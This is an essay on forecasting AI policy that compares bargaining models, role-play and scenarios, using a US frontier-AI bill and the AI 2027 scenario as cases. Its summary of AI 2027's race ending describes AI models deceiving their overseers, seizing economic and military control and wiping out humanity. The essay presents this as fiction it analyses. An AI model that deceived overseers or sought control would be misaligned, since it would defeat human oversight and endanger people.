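# Forecasting AI policy by modelling the actors: bargaining models, role-play and wargames compared with scenarios

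## What is being compared, and how a forecast is scored

Forecasting by modelling the actors means predicting how a law, treaty or dispute will end from what the parties want and how much power they have. The forecaster describes each party, then uses a calculation or a group of role-players to work out the outcome. Political scientists, intelligence agencies and armed forces have used such methods for decades, and researchers now apply them to AI governance. The familiar alternative is a scenario narrative, a written, step-by-step story of how the future might unfold. It is hard to establish whether modelling the actors predicts better than scenarios, because the two produce different kinds of statement and people seldom score them alike.

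Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether the US Congress will pass a law on frontier AI, the models that take the most computation to train, by the end of 2027, and how strict that law will be. One bill on the subject is the FRONTIER Act, which has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It was introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 and went to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. The very largest would also have to retain a licensed outside verifier, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

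A scenario writer would answer with a story. In spring, a model escapes its developer's control and disables a hospital network. Hearings follow, the sponsors reintroduce their bill and give up the outside verifiers to win over the White House, and the President signs it in October. Both answers (yes, and moderately strict) follow from the story, and the reader can trace every step.

A bargaining modeller would list the parties (the White House, the bill's sponsors, the Senate negotiators, the companies and the states) rather than write a story. The modeller would then give each party a few numbers and apply fixed rules that turn those numbers into an outcome.

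A role-play organiser would recruit people to play the parties. Each player reads a short description of a role and the dispute, and the group negotiates until it decides or runs out of time. If seven of ten groups agree on a law with outside audits, that is the forecast. Researchers call this simulated interaction.

### Turning a dispute into numbers

The bargaining modeller needs the most explicit inputs. The first is an issue scale, on which the modeller places the possible outcomes of one disputed question from 0 to 100. If the question is how strictly to regulate developers, 0 could stand for voluntary promises only, 30 for a duty to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, 60 for outside audits and temporary emergency orders like those in the FRONTIER Act, and 100 for government approval before every release. A party's position is the point on the scale it argues for. Its salience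 is how much it cares about the issue compared with other matters. Its influence is how much it could sway the outcome if it used all its power.

Public statements give a rough idea of the positions. The White House has been sceptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' article on an earlier draft of the bill, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

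| Party | Position | Influence | Salience | Influence × salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| House sponsors | 60 | 50 | 0.6 | 30 |
| Senate negotiators | 80 | 50 | 0.4 | 20 |

The simplest bargaining model averages the parties' positions, weighting each by influence times salience. Here the average is 39, which corresponds to a law that makes companies publish and report, with little outside checking. If the White House became busy with other things and its salience fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the average would rise to 51. More elaborate models add rounds in which the parties threaten, concede or trade.

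One scale is rarely enough to model the positions on a bill. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. One of its sponsors, Scott Peters, praised it in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte for setting uniform standards in place of a patchwork of fifty states. In November three other members of the House published the outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. Both bills include safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency powers, so their backers would probably sit close together on a scale of strictness, but they differ widely on state law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quotes Jacobs calling the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", which would leave states free to go further. A modeller therefore needs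 a second scale for state powers, and may find that a party concedes on one scale to win on the other. The table also needs more parties, since groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

In serious applications the numbers come mostly from interviews. *DEU IV* (Bicchi and Arregui, 2026), a dataset on decision-making in the European Union, draws on interviews with 119 policy experts, along with documents and amendments. It records what each party wanted before negotiations and what the final law said, for 113 controversial issues in the European Parliament's 2019–2024 term. Collecting this data takes a lot of work per forecast. A scenario writer can start without any data, and a role-play organiser needs descriptions of roles but no numbers.

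### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and exploratory scenarios

A forecast can be scored only if it is a claim that events can show to be right or wrong. "Congress will pass a federal law on frontier AI by 31 December 2027, with a probability of 30 percent" qualifies. So does "the law will land at 39 on the strictness scale", if the forecaster has defined the scale in advance. Someone also has to decide beforehand whether borderline cases count, such as Congress folding two clauses of the FRONTIER Act into a defence bill.

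A conditional forecast has the form "if X, then Y", such as "if the President publicly backs the bill, Congress will pass it within six months". Lobbyists and officials often want this kind of forecast most, and models of the actors suit it well because the modeller can change one input and rerun the calculation. It is harder to test, though, because nobody can score the claim if the President never backs the bill. A forecaster can make a claim for each branch, but events will test only one of them.

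A scenario may make no claim of either kind. The 2007 review *The Current state of scenario development* notes that some people use the word for any description of an alternative future and others reserve it for stories. Under either definition, the writer need not think that future likely. According to the OTexts online textbook chapter *Scenario forecasting*, forecasts made by other methods are usually meant as likely outcomes, while each scenario may have a low probability, and the spread between best and worst cases helps people plan for contingencies. It would be unfair to mark such a scenario wrong just because its future did not happen.

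An exploratory scenario can mislead when readers treat it as a prediction, or when its writers partly intend it as one. Adding detail makes a story more persuasive but less probable. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. The fair way to score a scenario is to check each of its dated claims separately, though this doesn't show whether the story linking them was right.

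### Hit rates, errors and baselines

The hit rate is the share of forecasts judged correct. Someone who predicts the outcomes of ten bills and gets nine right has a hit rate of 90 percent, but even a rate that high may be worthless.

*GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models that forecast AI policy, counts 558 AI-related bills in the US Congress since 2015, of which 14 had become law. Someone who predicted that every bill would fail would have been right about 544 of them, or 97.5 percent, so a method with a 90 percent hit rate would do worse on those bills. In a dispute with four equally likely outcomes, random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time, and a 90 percent hit rate would be remarkable. The simple forecast that a method has to beat is called its baseline. Common baselines are "nothing changes", "guess the middle of the scale" and the base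 rate, meaning how often such things have happened before. The CIA's well-known figure of about 90 percent for a bargaining model also needs to be compared with a baseline.

Choosing the baseline takes some judgement. The 2.5 percent of AI bills that became law is a sensible starting point for the FRONTIER Act, but the 558 bills will include some that never had much support. A bill with sponsors from both parties and a competing draft in the Senate presumably has better odds, and a forecasting method should estimate how much better.

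Balanced accuracy averages two hit rates, one for events that happened and one for events that did not, so that the more common outcome doesn't dominate the score. If 10 of 100 bills pass, a forecaster who always predicts failure has an overall hit rate of 90 percent but a balanced accuracy of 50 percent, the average of 0 and 100. A second forecaster, who correctly predicts 8 of the 10 successes and 72 of the 90 failures, scores 80 percent on both measures. Anyone preparing for a new law would prefer the second forecaster, despite the lower overall hit rate.

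Even balanced accuracy needs a baseline, because a score that seems good alone can be worse than a simple rule's. In tests by Le and colleagues, a language model given only the bill reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80. A rule that used only the jurisdiction reached 0.86, because some legislatures adopt far more of the measures in the collection than others do. The model beat that rule, with 0.89, only when it also received a dated list of earlier events.

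For questions on an issue scale, the usual measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance in points between forecast and outcome. Suppose a model forecasts 40, 60 and 40 on three issues and the outcomes are 30, 70 and 10. The errors are 10, 10 and 30, which average 16.7 points. Guessing 50 every time would have given errors of 20, 20 and 40, which average 26.7, so the model beat this baseline by 10 points. A forecast can have a small error and still count as a miss in a hit rate. If the forecast is 39 and the law lands at 45, the error is only 6 points, but a strict judge would call the forecast incorrect. Published hit rates therefore depend a good deal on who judged the forecasts and how generously.

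### Why the date of publication matters

An advance test scores a forecast that its makers recorded before the event. A retrospective test runs a method on a case whose outcome is already known. Retrospective tests are easier to run and far more common, but they deserve less weight.

The table above shows why. Suppose the law ends up at 45. The model forecast 39, but it gives 45 if the modeller sets the White House's salience at 0.33 instead of 0.5. No interview could measure salience finely enough to rule that change out, and an honest modeller could make it. Experts who describe the parties' positions after the event may also remember them differently because they know the outcome. And people who try ten cases may publish only the four the model got right.

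Forecasts by language models are also harder to score, because the models may have read about the outcome in training. Le and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 0.96 for a version in which several model-driven agents reasoned about the bill, but they label that figure contaminated and treat it only as an upper bound. An uncontaminated test was hard to build because adoption is known at once, while failure is settled only when the legislature adjourns, which can take two years. Among recent measures they found only three settled failures, so they have set aside 68 dated predictions to score after 3 January 2027.

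Retrospective tests can still be useful for comparing models. If two models get the same inputs on the same past disputes, hindsight in those inputs helps both, so a difference in their accuracy can still be informative. A model that cannot reproduce known outcomes even with that help is unlikely to do better on unknown ones. But only a test on forecasts made in advance rules out hindsight. Researchers have run a few such tests. Before the 2015 Paris climate conference, Climate Home News published forecasts from a bargaining model and from a survey of 39 experts, along with a promise from two of the forecasters to assess them afterwards.

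### How far the methods have met on the same questions

The cleanest way to rank methods is to give them identical questions, collect all the answers before the events and apply one scoring rule. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe such a tournament as a level playing field for individuals, teams and algorithms. Scenario narratives, bargaining models and role-play have mostly been tested separately, on different questions and with different scores, so any ranking of the three is indirect.

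Some of these methods have been compared directly, but neither comparison below included scenarios. For the Paris climate talks, Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compared an expert survey with two bargaining models and tried to use the same questions and answer options for all three, according to Climate Home News' *‘Predictioneers’ forecast Paris climate talks outcome with game theory*. *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* found that role-playing groups picked the actual outcomes of a set of real conflicts about twice as often as game theorists did.

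The closest thing to a scored test of scenario methods is probably a forecasting tournament sponsored by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned forecasters to receive scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities, use decision trees and avoid overpredicting change. Probability training taught them to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. In the first year, 85 questions closed, including whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a given date.

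The researchers used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened, so that 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Forecasters with scenario training scored better than those with no training, and those with probability training scored better still. Both differences were small but statistically significant, the second less firmly (p = .026). Among people working alone, the average score in the middle weeks of a question was 0.40 with no training, 0.40 with scenario training and 0.36 with probability training. In teams, during the last week, those with scenario training scored slightly worse than those with none (0.24 against 0.22). They kept only the more effective approaches for the second year and dropped scenario training.

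This is weak evidence against scenarios as forecasts. The experiment tested a short course in thinking with scenarios. It did not score narratives that people had spent months writing, and no one in it modelled the parties to a dispute. It does suggest that a forecaster with an hour to spend on the FRONTIER Act would do better to look up how often such bills pass than to imagine how this one might.

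Without a shared tournament, the best number for comparing studies is each one's margin over its own baseline. The comparison is still imperfect, because a ten-point reduction in mean error on a hundred European issues and a gain of thirty percentage points on eight conflicts can't be converted to a common scale.

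## AI 2027: a scenario checked against events

Unlike most scenario writers, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) meant their story, *AI 2027*, as a forecast, and said their goal was predictive accuracy. Its short dated chapters cover the few years after publication. AI companies automate their own research, and by December 2027 one of them has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The team also planned prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

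The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster with a strong record. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean had worked on AI policy, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging. The team started from the present and wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and started again. They drew on trends, comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis.

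AI 2027 based its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 heavily on straight-line extrapolation of computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. It described its forecasts beyond 2026 as much less certain, and said progress during 2027 could be about five times slower or faster than in the story.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the field and a Chinese one called DeepCent follows. China steals OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that a newer model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to stop using it, and the story has a different ending for each choice. In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, later models deceive their overseers and gain control of the economy and the armed forces, and in 2030 the AIs wipe out humanity.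 In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, outside researchers help build a model that humans can oversee, and the US and China reach a deal, though a small group of Americans ends up with enormous power. The team wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They added the other to show how things could go better, and they recommend neither.

### The political claims up to the end of 2026

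AI 2027 can already be checked against events, except for its two endings. Most scoring of the scenario has focused on its technical claims, but someone who forecasts laws and disputes needs to know how accurate its political claims were.

The most detailed check of the scenario's China predictions comes from its own team. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead compared the mid-2026 chapter with events in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and called it more of a miss, while noting that they aren't China experts. Traders on the prediction market Manifold had also doubted the chapter's central claim, that China would nationalise AI research. At one point they gave it a 9 percent chance in *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*

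News reports give partial counts of protesters. Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026) reported that up to 500 people joined a London march in February, which the organisers called the largest AI protest in history. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported that about two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco office on 20 October, during a walkout in 50 American cities and college campuses.

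The US Defense Department announced on 16 June 2025 that it had awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for military and administrative uses.

| Claim, with its date in the story | What had happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| China's leader starts to nationalise AI research, and companies begin sharing their work (mid-2026) | Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of it by August and thought they would have heard | Wrong |
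| A new zone at the Tianwan nuclear plant receives over 80 percent of China's new AI chips (mid-2026) | Lifland and colleagues saw no heavy state push to acquire computing power | Wrong |
| China's best models trail the best American ones by about six months (mid-2026) | About four months on one index, which may understate the gap | Right |
| China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power (mid-2026) | Still a reasonable estimate to Lifland and colleagues, who lack good data | Unclear |
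| Chinese officials discuss blockading or invading Taiwan and plan to steal OpenBrain's model (mid-2026) | Governments do not publish such discussions | Unclear |
| The leading US company can protect itself against top criminal groups and disgruntled insiders (mid-2026) | Lifland and colleagues judged that OpenAI and Anthropic could not yet do so against AI agents | Wrong |
| The Pentagon contracts directly with the leading AI company for cyber, data analysis and research (late 2026) | It signed an agreement with OpenAI in June 2025 | Right, but 18 months early |
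| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington (late 2026) | Protests in 50 cities and campuses; the published counts, from London and San Francisco, are far smaller | Unclear, leaning wrong |
| Mainstream opinion turns from "maybe the hype will blow over" to "the next big thing" (late 2026) | The survey the team tracks shows no rise in public attention, though they think attention has grown | Unclear |

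How accurate the Pentagon prediction was depends on the edition. In the PDF of *AI 2027*, the Pentagon "quietly begins contracting" with OpenBrain in late 2026. On the website, it begins "scaling up" its contracts, which better fits the real agreement, signed in 2025. The team also correctly guessed the legal form, an "other transaction" agreement that avoids normal procurement rules, though they said in a footnote that they had picked it only to be concrete.

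A forecast that nothing would change is a fair baseline. On the five claims with a clear verdict, it would have scored about four, missing only the Pentagon agreement, while the scenario scored two. The sample is small, and the first two claims really describe the same event. Still, the scenario did well when it extended a trend and badly when it predicted a sudden, dramatic government decision.

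Other AI forecasts have had similar trouble with politics. Kokotajlo made his reputation with a 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", which anticipated several technical developments. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, lists what that scenario got wrong. The US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, well before the scenario's date of mid-2024, and the expected rise in AI-generated propaganda did not happen. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, predicted that the US government would launch a formal project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* found growing national-security involvement but no such project, and left the claim open.

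A score based on written claims also misses what a story leaves out. AI 2027 contains no bill or hearing in Congress up to the end of 2026. The reason, given in a footnote to a later chapter, is that Congress is too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President to stop OpenBrain. Legislators first become important in October 2027, when they issue subpoenas. In fact, the FRONTIER Act reached the House in July 2026, and Kokotajlo himself testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to the blog of the AI Futures Project, the team's organisation. The footnote may still turn out to be right, since neither a hearing nor a bill in committee stops a company. But the story gave readers no reason to watch Congress in 2026.

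### How the team graded itself

The team has published two gradings, and both measure how fast events moved compared with the scenario. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, the scenario has AI company valuations reaching $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that figure in October, six months after publication, which is a pace of roughly a third.

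In February 2026, the AI 2027 team estimated that overall progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The team had also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent.

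Comparing the scenario with other forecasts helps show whether it added anything. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of forecasts for that year. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, compared with an actual score of 81 percent, and underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. Like the respondents, the scenario was too optimistic about coding, but its revenue forecast was more accurate. The two revenue forecasts covered different sets of companies, however.

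The estimate of the overall pace depends on how one averages the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and they didn't want one topic to dominate. This gave 58 to 66 percent of the scenario's pace. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. By then they had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which may explain part of the rise.

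Outside readers have found other weak points. The grading's figure for the speed-up that AI gives to software research was especially low, at 17 percent. One of the graders explained in an exchange at Second Thoughts that this came mostly from a lower estimate of the speed-up at the start, and little from slower growth since. Nobody measures that speed-up directly, so the graders were comparing one of their own estimates with another. A reader of the February post objected that some verbal predictions were too vague to mark, such as the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently". An independent project, the *AI 2027 Tracker*, deals with this by giving each prediction its own page that lists the evidence for and against it and what would change its status. AI agents collect the evidence and a person approves each change.

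A measure of pace also can't capture the kind of error that matters most in politics. A slower pace would account for China centralising its AI companies in 2028, but not for China never doing so. Similarly, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it in the story, but Lifland and Kokotajlo's February grading found that the top US companies were probably within two months of each other. Much of the later politics depends on the larger gap, because the President deals with one company, builds up one contract and sets up one oversight committee. If several companies were roughly level, each could undercut a deal that another made with the government. Anyone modelling the actors would need to include more parties and would probably get a different outcome.

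### What the revised dates mean

The team has moved its dates for major advances both later and earlier, and readers have often misunderstood the original date. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, the team explained that 2027 had been their modal year, meaning the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the advances had a 50 percent chance of happening, were later. Lifland's median for an AI that could do all the coding work of the best engineers was 2030.

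When the team published a new forecast at the turn of the year, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", and superintelligence in 2034. The article compared a new median with an old mode, which made the delay look larger than it was.

Kokotajlo then moved his median for an "automated coder" back from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The team defines this milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August, and Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress at 75 percent of the scenario's pace would reach the milestone in mid-2027.

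The August update also changed what the team forecasts. From then on, its dates would assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government stepping in to slow it. The team thinks this is more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. Because the dates are now conditional, a milestone that arrives late will no longer count against the team if Congress or the President has slowed AI development. The forecasts also include no probability of such a slowdown.

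### Why detail makes a story more convincing and less likely

After 2026, the scenario requires several political events to happen in turn, including these five. China centralises its AI work, China steals a leading model, the US government gets a formal say in running the leading company, a whistleblower leaks a damaging memo, and the officials in charge decide to continue anyway. If each has a 70 percent chance, which is generous, and the events are independent, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent.

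Assuming independence probably makes the chance too low, because fast AI progress would make several of these events more likely at once. If the five always happened together or not at all, the chance of all five would be 70 percent. The true chance is probably between the two figures. Adding a sixth event could never raise the chance, because every future that contains all six also contains the first five.

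People often judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone, an error called the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in a 1983 paper that included a test on professional forecasters. At a conference in 1982, they asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability of that suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. Both events together can't be more probable than the suspension alone, yet the average estimate was 0.47 percent for both and 0.14 percent for the suspension alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

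AI 2027 is full of such reasons. The General Secretary gives in to hawks in his party, and the President worries that the AIs are flattering him. Each detail explains the next event and gives the reader something to picture. The team wrote that the scenario depicts one of many possible futures, but a reader can accept that and still come away thinking this one is likely.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

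One possible remedy is to write several scenarios, so that the reader sees more than one future. Philip Tetlock, who has also criticised bargaining models, tested this idea in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his book on two decades of predictions by political experts. He ran the scenario exercises in the early 1990s on the future of Canada, which Quebec might have left, and the future of Japan.

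Participants first gave probabilities for a few broad futures, such as the status quo continuing or the country breaking up. They then worked through scenarios that split these futures into narrower ones and described what might lead to each, and gave probabilities again. The futures covered all the possibilities without overlapping, so their probabilities should have added up to one.

After the exercise, the probabilities often added up to more than 100 percent. For example, an expert might give Canada an 80 percent chance of staying together and a 20 percent chance of breaking up. The expert then reads about four ways it could break up, finds each fairly plausible and gives each 10 percent. This doubles the chance of a break-up to 40 percent, so the total is 120 percent unless the expert also lowers the 80.

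The effect was strongest among people Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Those he called hedgehogs, who see politics through one big idea, found it easier to dismiss scenarios that didn't fit. Foxes were the better forecasters elsewhere in the book, so the exercise most harmed the people with the best judgment. The foxes gave too much probability to too many dramatic changes, most of which, such as the breakup of Canada, never happened. The scenario training in the later forecasting tournament was milder, since it warned people against this mistake.

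A team writing scenarios about the FRONTIER Act can easily guard against this by giving each scenario a probability, adding a line for "anything else", and checking that the total is 100 percent. If someone then proposes a new way for the bill to pass, the team has to lower the probability of one or more of the other lines to include it.

### Do scenarios prepare people?

Many scenario planners would object to judging a scenario by its accuracy, because they think its purpose is to make people consider events they would otherwise ignore and to expose their assumptions. *AI 2027* includes a version of this defence alongside its claim to accuracy. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their work to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan, and they write that describing the whole scenario made them notice questions they hadn't considered.

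The best-known evidence comes from the oil company Shell. Pierre Wack, who led its scenario work, wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985 that Shell's planners had told managers an oil price shock was possible before the 1973 shock happened. Shell then adapted faster than its rivals. This is an insider's account of one success, and it leaves out firms that wrote scenarios and gained nothing.

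There is less evidence from controlled studies. In an experiment with management students, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, 2013) found that working through a scenario process reduced the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. The experiment tested students' decisions in a classroom, so it doesn't show whether organisations that use scenarios cope better with a crisis years later.

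AI 2027 got attention. Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it, and Kokotajlo gave Senate testimony in 2026. Neither fact shows that any government is better prepared. To show that, one would need a decision that officials made differently because of the scenario, and a later event that tested it.

There is better evidence that the scenario exposed assumptions, at least the team's own. Because they had published numbers, they could see that they had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. They also found an error in a graph of their coding forecast. They have since rebuilt the model behind their dates and now use it to estimate how limits on computing power would change the pace of AI. In July 2026 they published a follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out what they call the least bad plan they know of. Most of the corrections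 concern technology, where the team had numbers to check. They published no comparable numbers for what Beijing or the White House wanted, how much each cared or how much power each had, so when the China chapter failed they had no specific estimate to correct.

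## The CIA's test of an expected-utility bargaining model

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, developed his original bargaining model in the 1980s. It uses each party's position, salience and influence, three numbers that AI 2027 lacked. The CIA called the model Policon and used it on foreign-policy questions. It is usually called the expected-utility model, because each party chooses the action with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability.

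In 1984 Bueno de Mesquita published a forecast that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would run Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini, with Khamenei slightly ahead. According to a 2007 profile published by the Hoover Institution, where he was a senior fellow, Iran experts denounced him as a quack at the next political science conference. Khomeini died in June 1989, Khamenei succeeded him, and Rafsanjani became president in August. The forecast was published five years earlier, so hindsight can't explain it. But one success doesn't show how often his forecasts are right, which is why the CIA's larger record matters.

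### How the model works

The modeller starts by interviewing experts on the country or issue. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), an online debate about forecasting, Bueno de Mesquita explained that he asks them for current facts, such as who wants to influence the decision and what outcome each party advocates, but not for predictions.

The modeller then finds the weighted median by lining the parties up along the issue scale and adding up influence times salience from one end. The weighted median is the position of the party at which the running sum passes half the total. That position would beat any other in a vote weighted by influence times salience.

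In the earlier example of a law on frontier AI, 0 stands for voluntary promises and 100 for government approval before every release. Suppose the example also includes the AI companies, and an accident has doubled the Senate negotiators' salience to 0.8. The numbers are still illustrative.

| Party | Position | Influence | Salience | Influence × salience | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
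| White House | 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| AI companies | 20 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 | 90 |
| House sponsors | 60 | 50 | 0.6 | 30 | 120 |
| Senate negotiators | 80 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 | 160 |

The weights total 160, and the running total passes half of that, 80, at the companies, so the weighted median is 20. The weighted mean is 39. The two differ because the median doesn't depend on how far away the other parties' positions are. If the Senate negotiators moved to 100, the mean would rise to 44 but the median would stay at 20.

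Each party then decides whether to challenge each of the others, which means pressing them to change their position. Suppose the White House is considering a challenge to the Senate negotiators. The model uses the target's salience as the probability that it will resist, so there is a 0.8 chance that the negotiators resist; otherwise they give in at once.

If they fight, the White House's chance of winning depends on who supports it. Each party backs whichever side is closer to its own position, and its support equals its weight times how much closer that side is. The White House contributes 50 × 70 = 3,500 to its own side, and the companies add 40 × 50 = 2,000. On the other side, the House sponsors contribute 30 × 30 = 900 and the Senate negotiators 40 × 70 = 2,800. The White House's probability of winning is its share of the total support, 5,500 / 9,200, or about 0.6.

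Let winning, where the negotiators adopt the White House's position, be worth 1, and losing, where the White House has to adopt theirs, be worth 0. The value of a challenge is then:

0.8 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0) + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68

The White House compares this with the value of waiting. The formula for waiting in Bueno de Mesquita's *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011) includes the probability, Q, that the other party stays where it is rather than moving towards the weighted median without any pressure. He sets Q at 0.5 when he has no separate estimate.

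If nothing changes, the result is halfway between winning and losing, so its utility is set at 0.5. If the negotiators move from 80 to 20, they cover 60 of the 70 points between the two sides, which is worth about 0.93 to the White House if utility is proportional to distance. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.93, or about 0.71. Challenging is worth slightly less, at 0.68, so the White House does not challenge.

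The result is sensitive to Q. If the modeller assumes that the negotiators will never move unless someone pushes them, Q is 1, waiting is worth only 0.5, and the White House challenges.

The negotiators make the same comparison from their side, and each party also estimates how the other sees the contest. If both expect to gain from a challenge, they come into conflict. If both expect to lose, neither moves. If both agree that one is stronger, the weaker one makes a concession whose size depends on how much each expects to gain or lose. For example, if the White House expects to gain 0.18 and the negotiators expect to lose 0.06, the negotiators move a third of the way toward the White House's position, from 80 to about 57.

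A party that faces several such demands at once accepts the most enforceable one or, if they are equally enforceable, the one that requires the smallest move. Once every party has moved, the modeller finds the new weighted median and begins another round. The forecast is the weighted median when bargaining ends.

The model also estimates how willing each party is to take risks. It treats a party as cautious if the others have little to gain by challenging it, since that suggests the party has chosen a safe position.

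Bueno de Mesquita designed the model for disputes in which parties can threaten each other. He expects it to do less well when the same parties bargain repeatedly and trade votes, as members of Congress often do. On the FRONTIER Act, a member might accept weaker audits in return for leaving the states free to regulate, and a model that handles one scale at a time would miss the trade.

### What "90 percent accurate" meant

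Stanley Feder spent twenty years as a political analyst at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council, and published evaluations of the model in 1995 and 2002. Citing these evaluations, Bueno de Mesquita reports that the model was about 90 percent accurate across more than 1,700 cases. In the Hoover Institution profile, Feder described the CIA's test as covering "scores of issues", with every forecast made before the event. The 1,700 cases may include every forecast made with the model, and the "scores" only those that the agency checked against its own analysts.

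Feder described a forecast as hitting the target if it was close to the actual outcome and the bull's-eye if it was exactly right. The figures below are for the model and for the analysts who supplied its data.

| | On target | Bull's-eye |
|---|---|---|
| Model | about 90% | about 60% |
| Analysts | about 90% | about 30% |

How close a forecast had to be to count as "on target" is less certain. Bueno de Mesquita himself wrote that the meaning of the 90 percent is "not as clear as I would like", because most of the published assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy. If outcomes fall evenly across a scale from 0 to 100, a forecaster who guesses 50 every time is right half the time if "on target" means within 25 points, and 80 percent of the time if it means within 40.

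The bull's-eye figures are more informative, because a lazy guess is rarely exactly right. The model beat the analysts by about 30 percentage points on this measure, but some of that margin may come from its forecasts being more specific. Feder said that the agency's ordinary analyses were vague compared with the model's forecasts, even when they were right. An analyst who writes that a government "will probably make some concessions" can't score a bull's-eye, while a model that has to produce a number sometimes will. If the analysts had also given numbers on the same scale, the comparison would have shown how much of the gain came from the bargaining calculation.

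Feder also valued the model for conditional forecasts. In a passage quoted in *Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010), he wrote that analysts could change an input and see how much the outcome moved, to learn what to watch. They could also look for governments in danger, since a head of government was vulnerable if the forecast outcome was far from their position. Feder reported that analysts had foreseen the fall of several governments this way. An AI policy analyst could use the same method to ask which party's change of mind would alter a bill most.

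### Did the model beat the experts, or their average?

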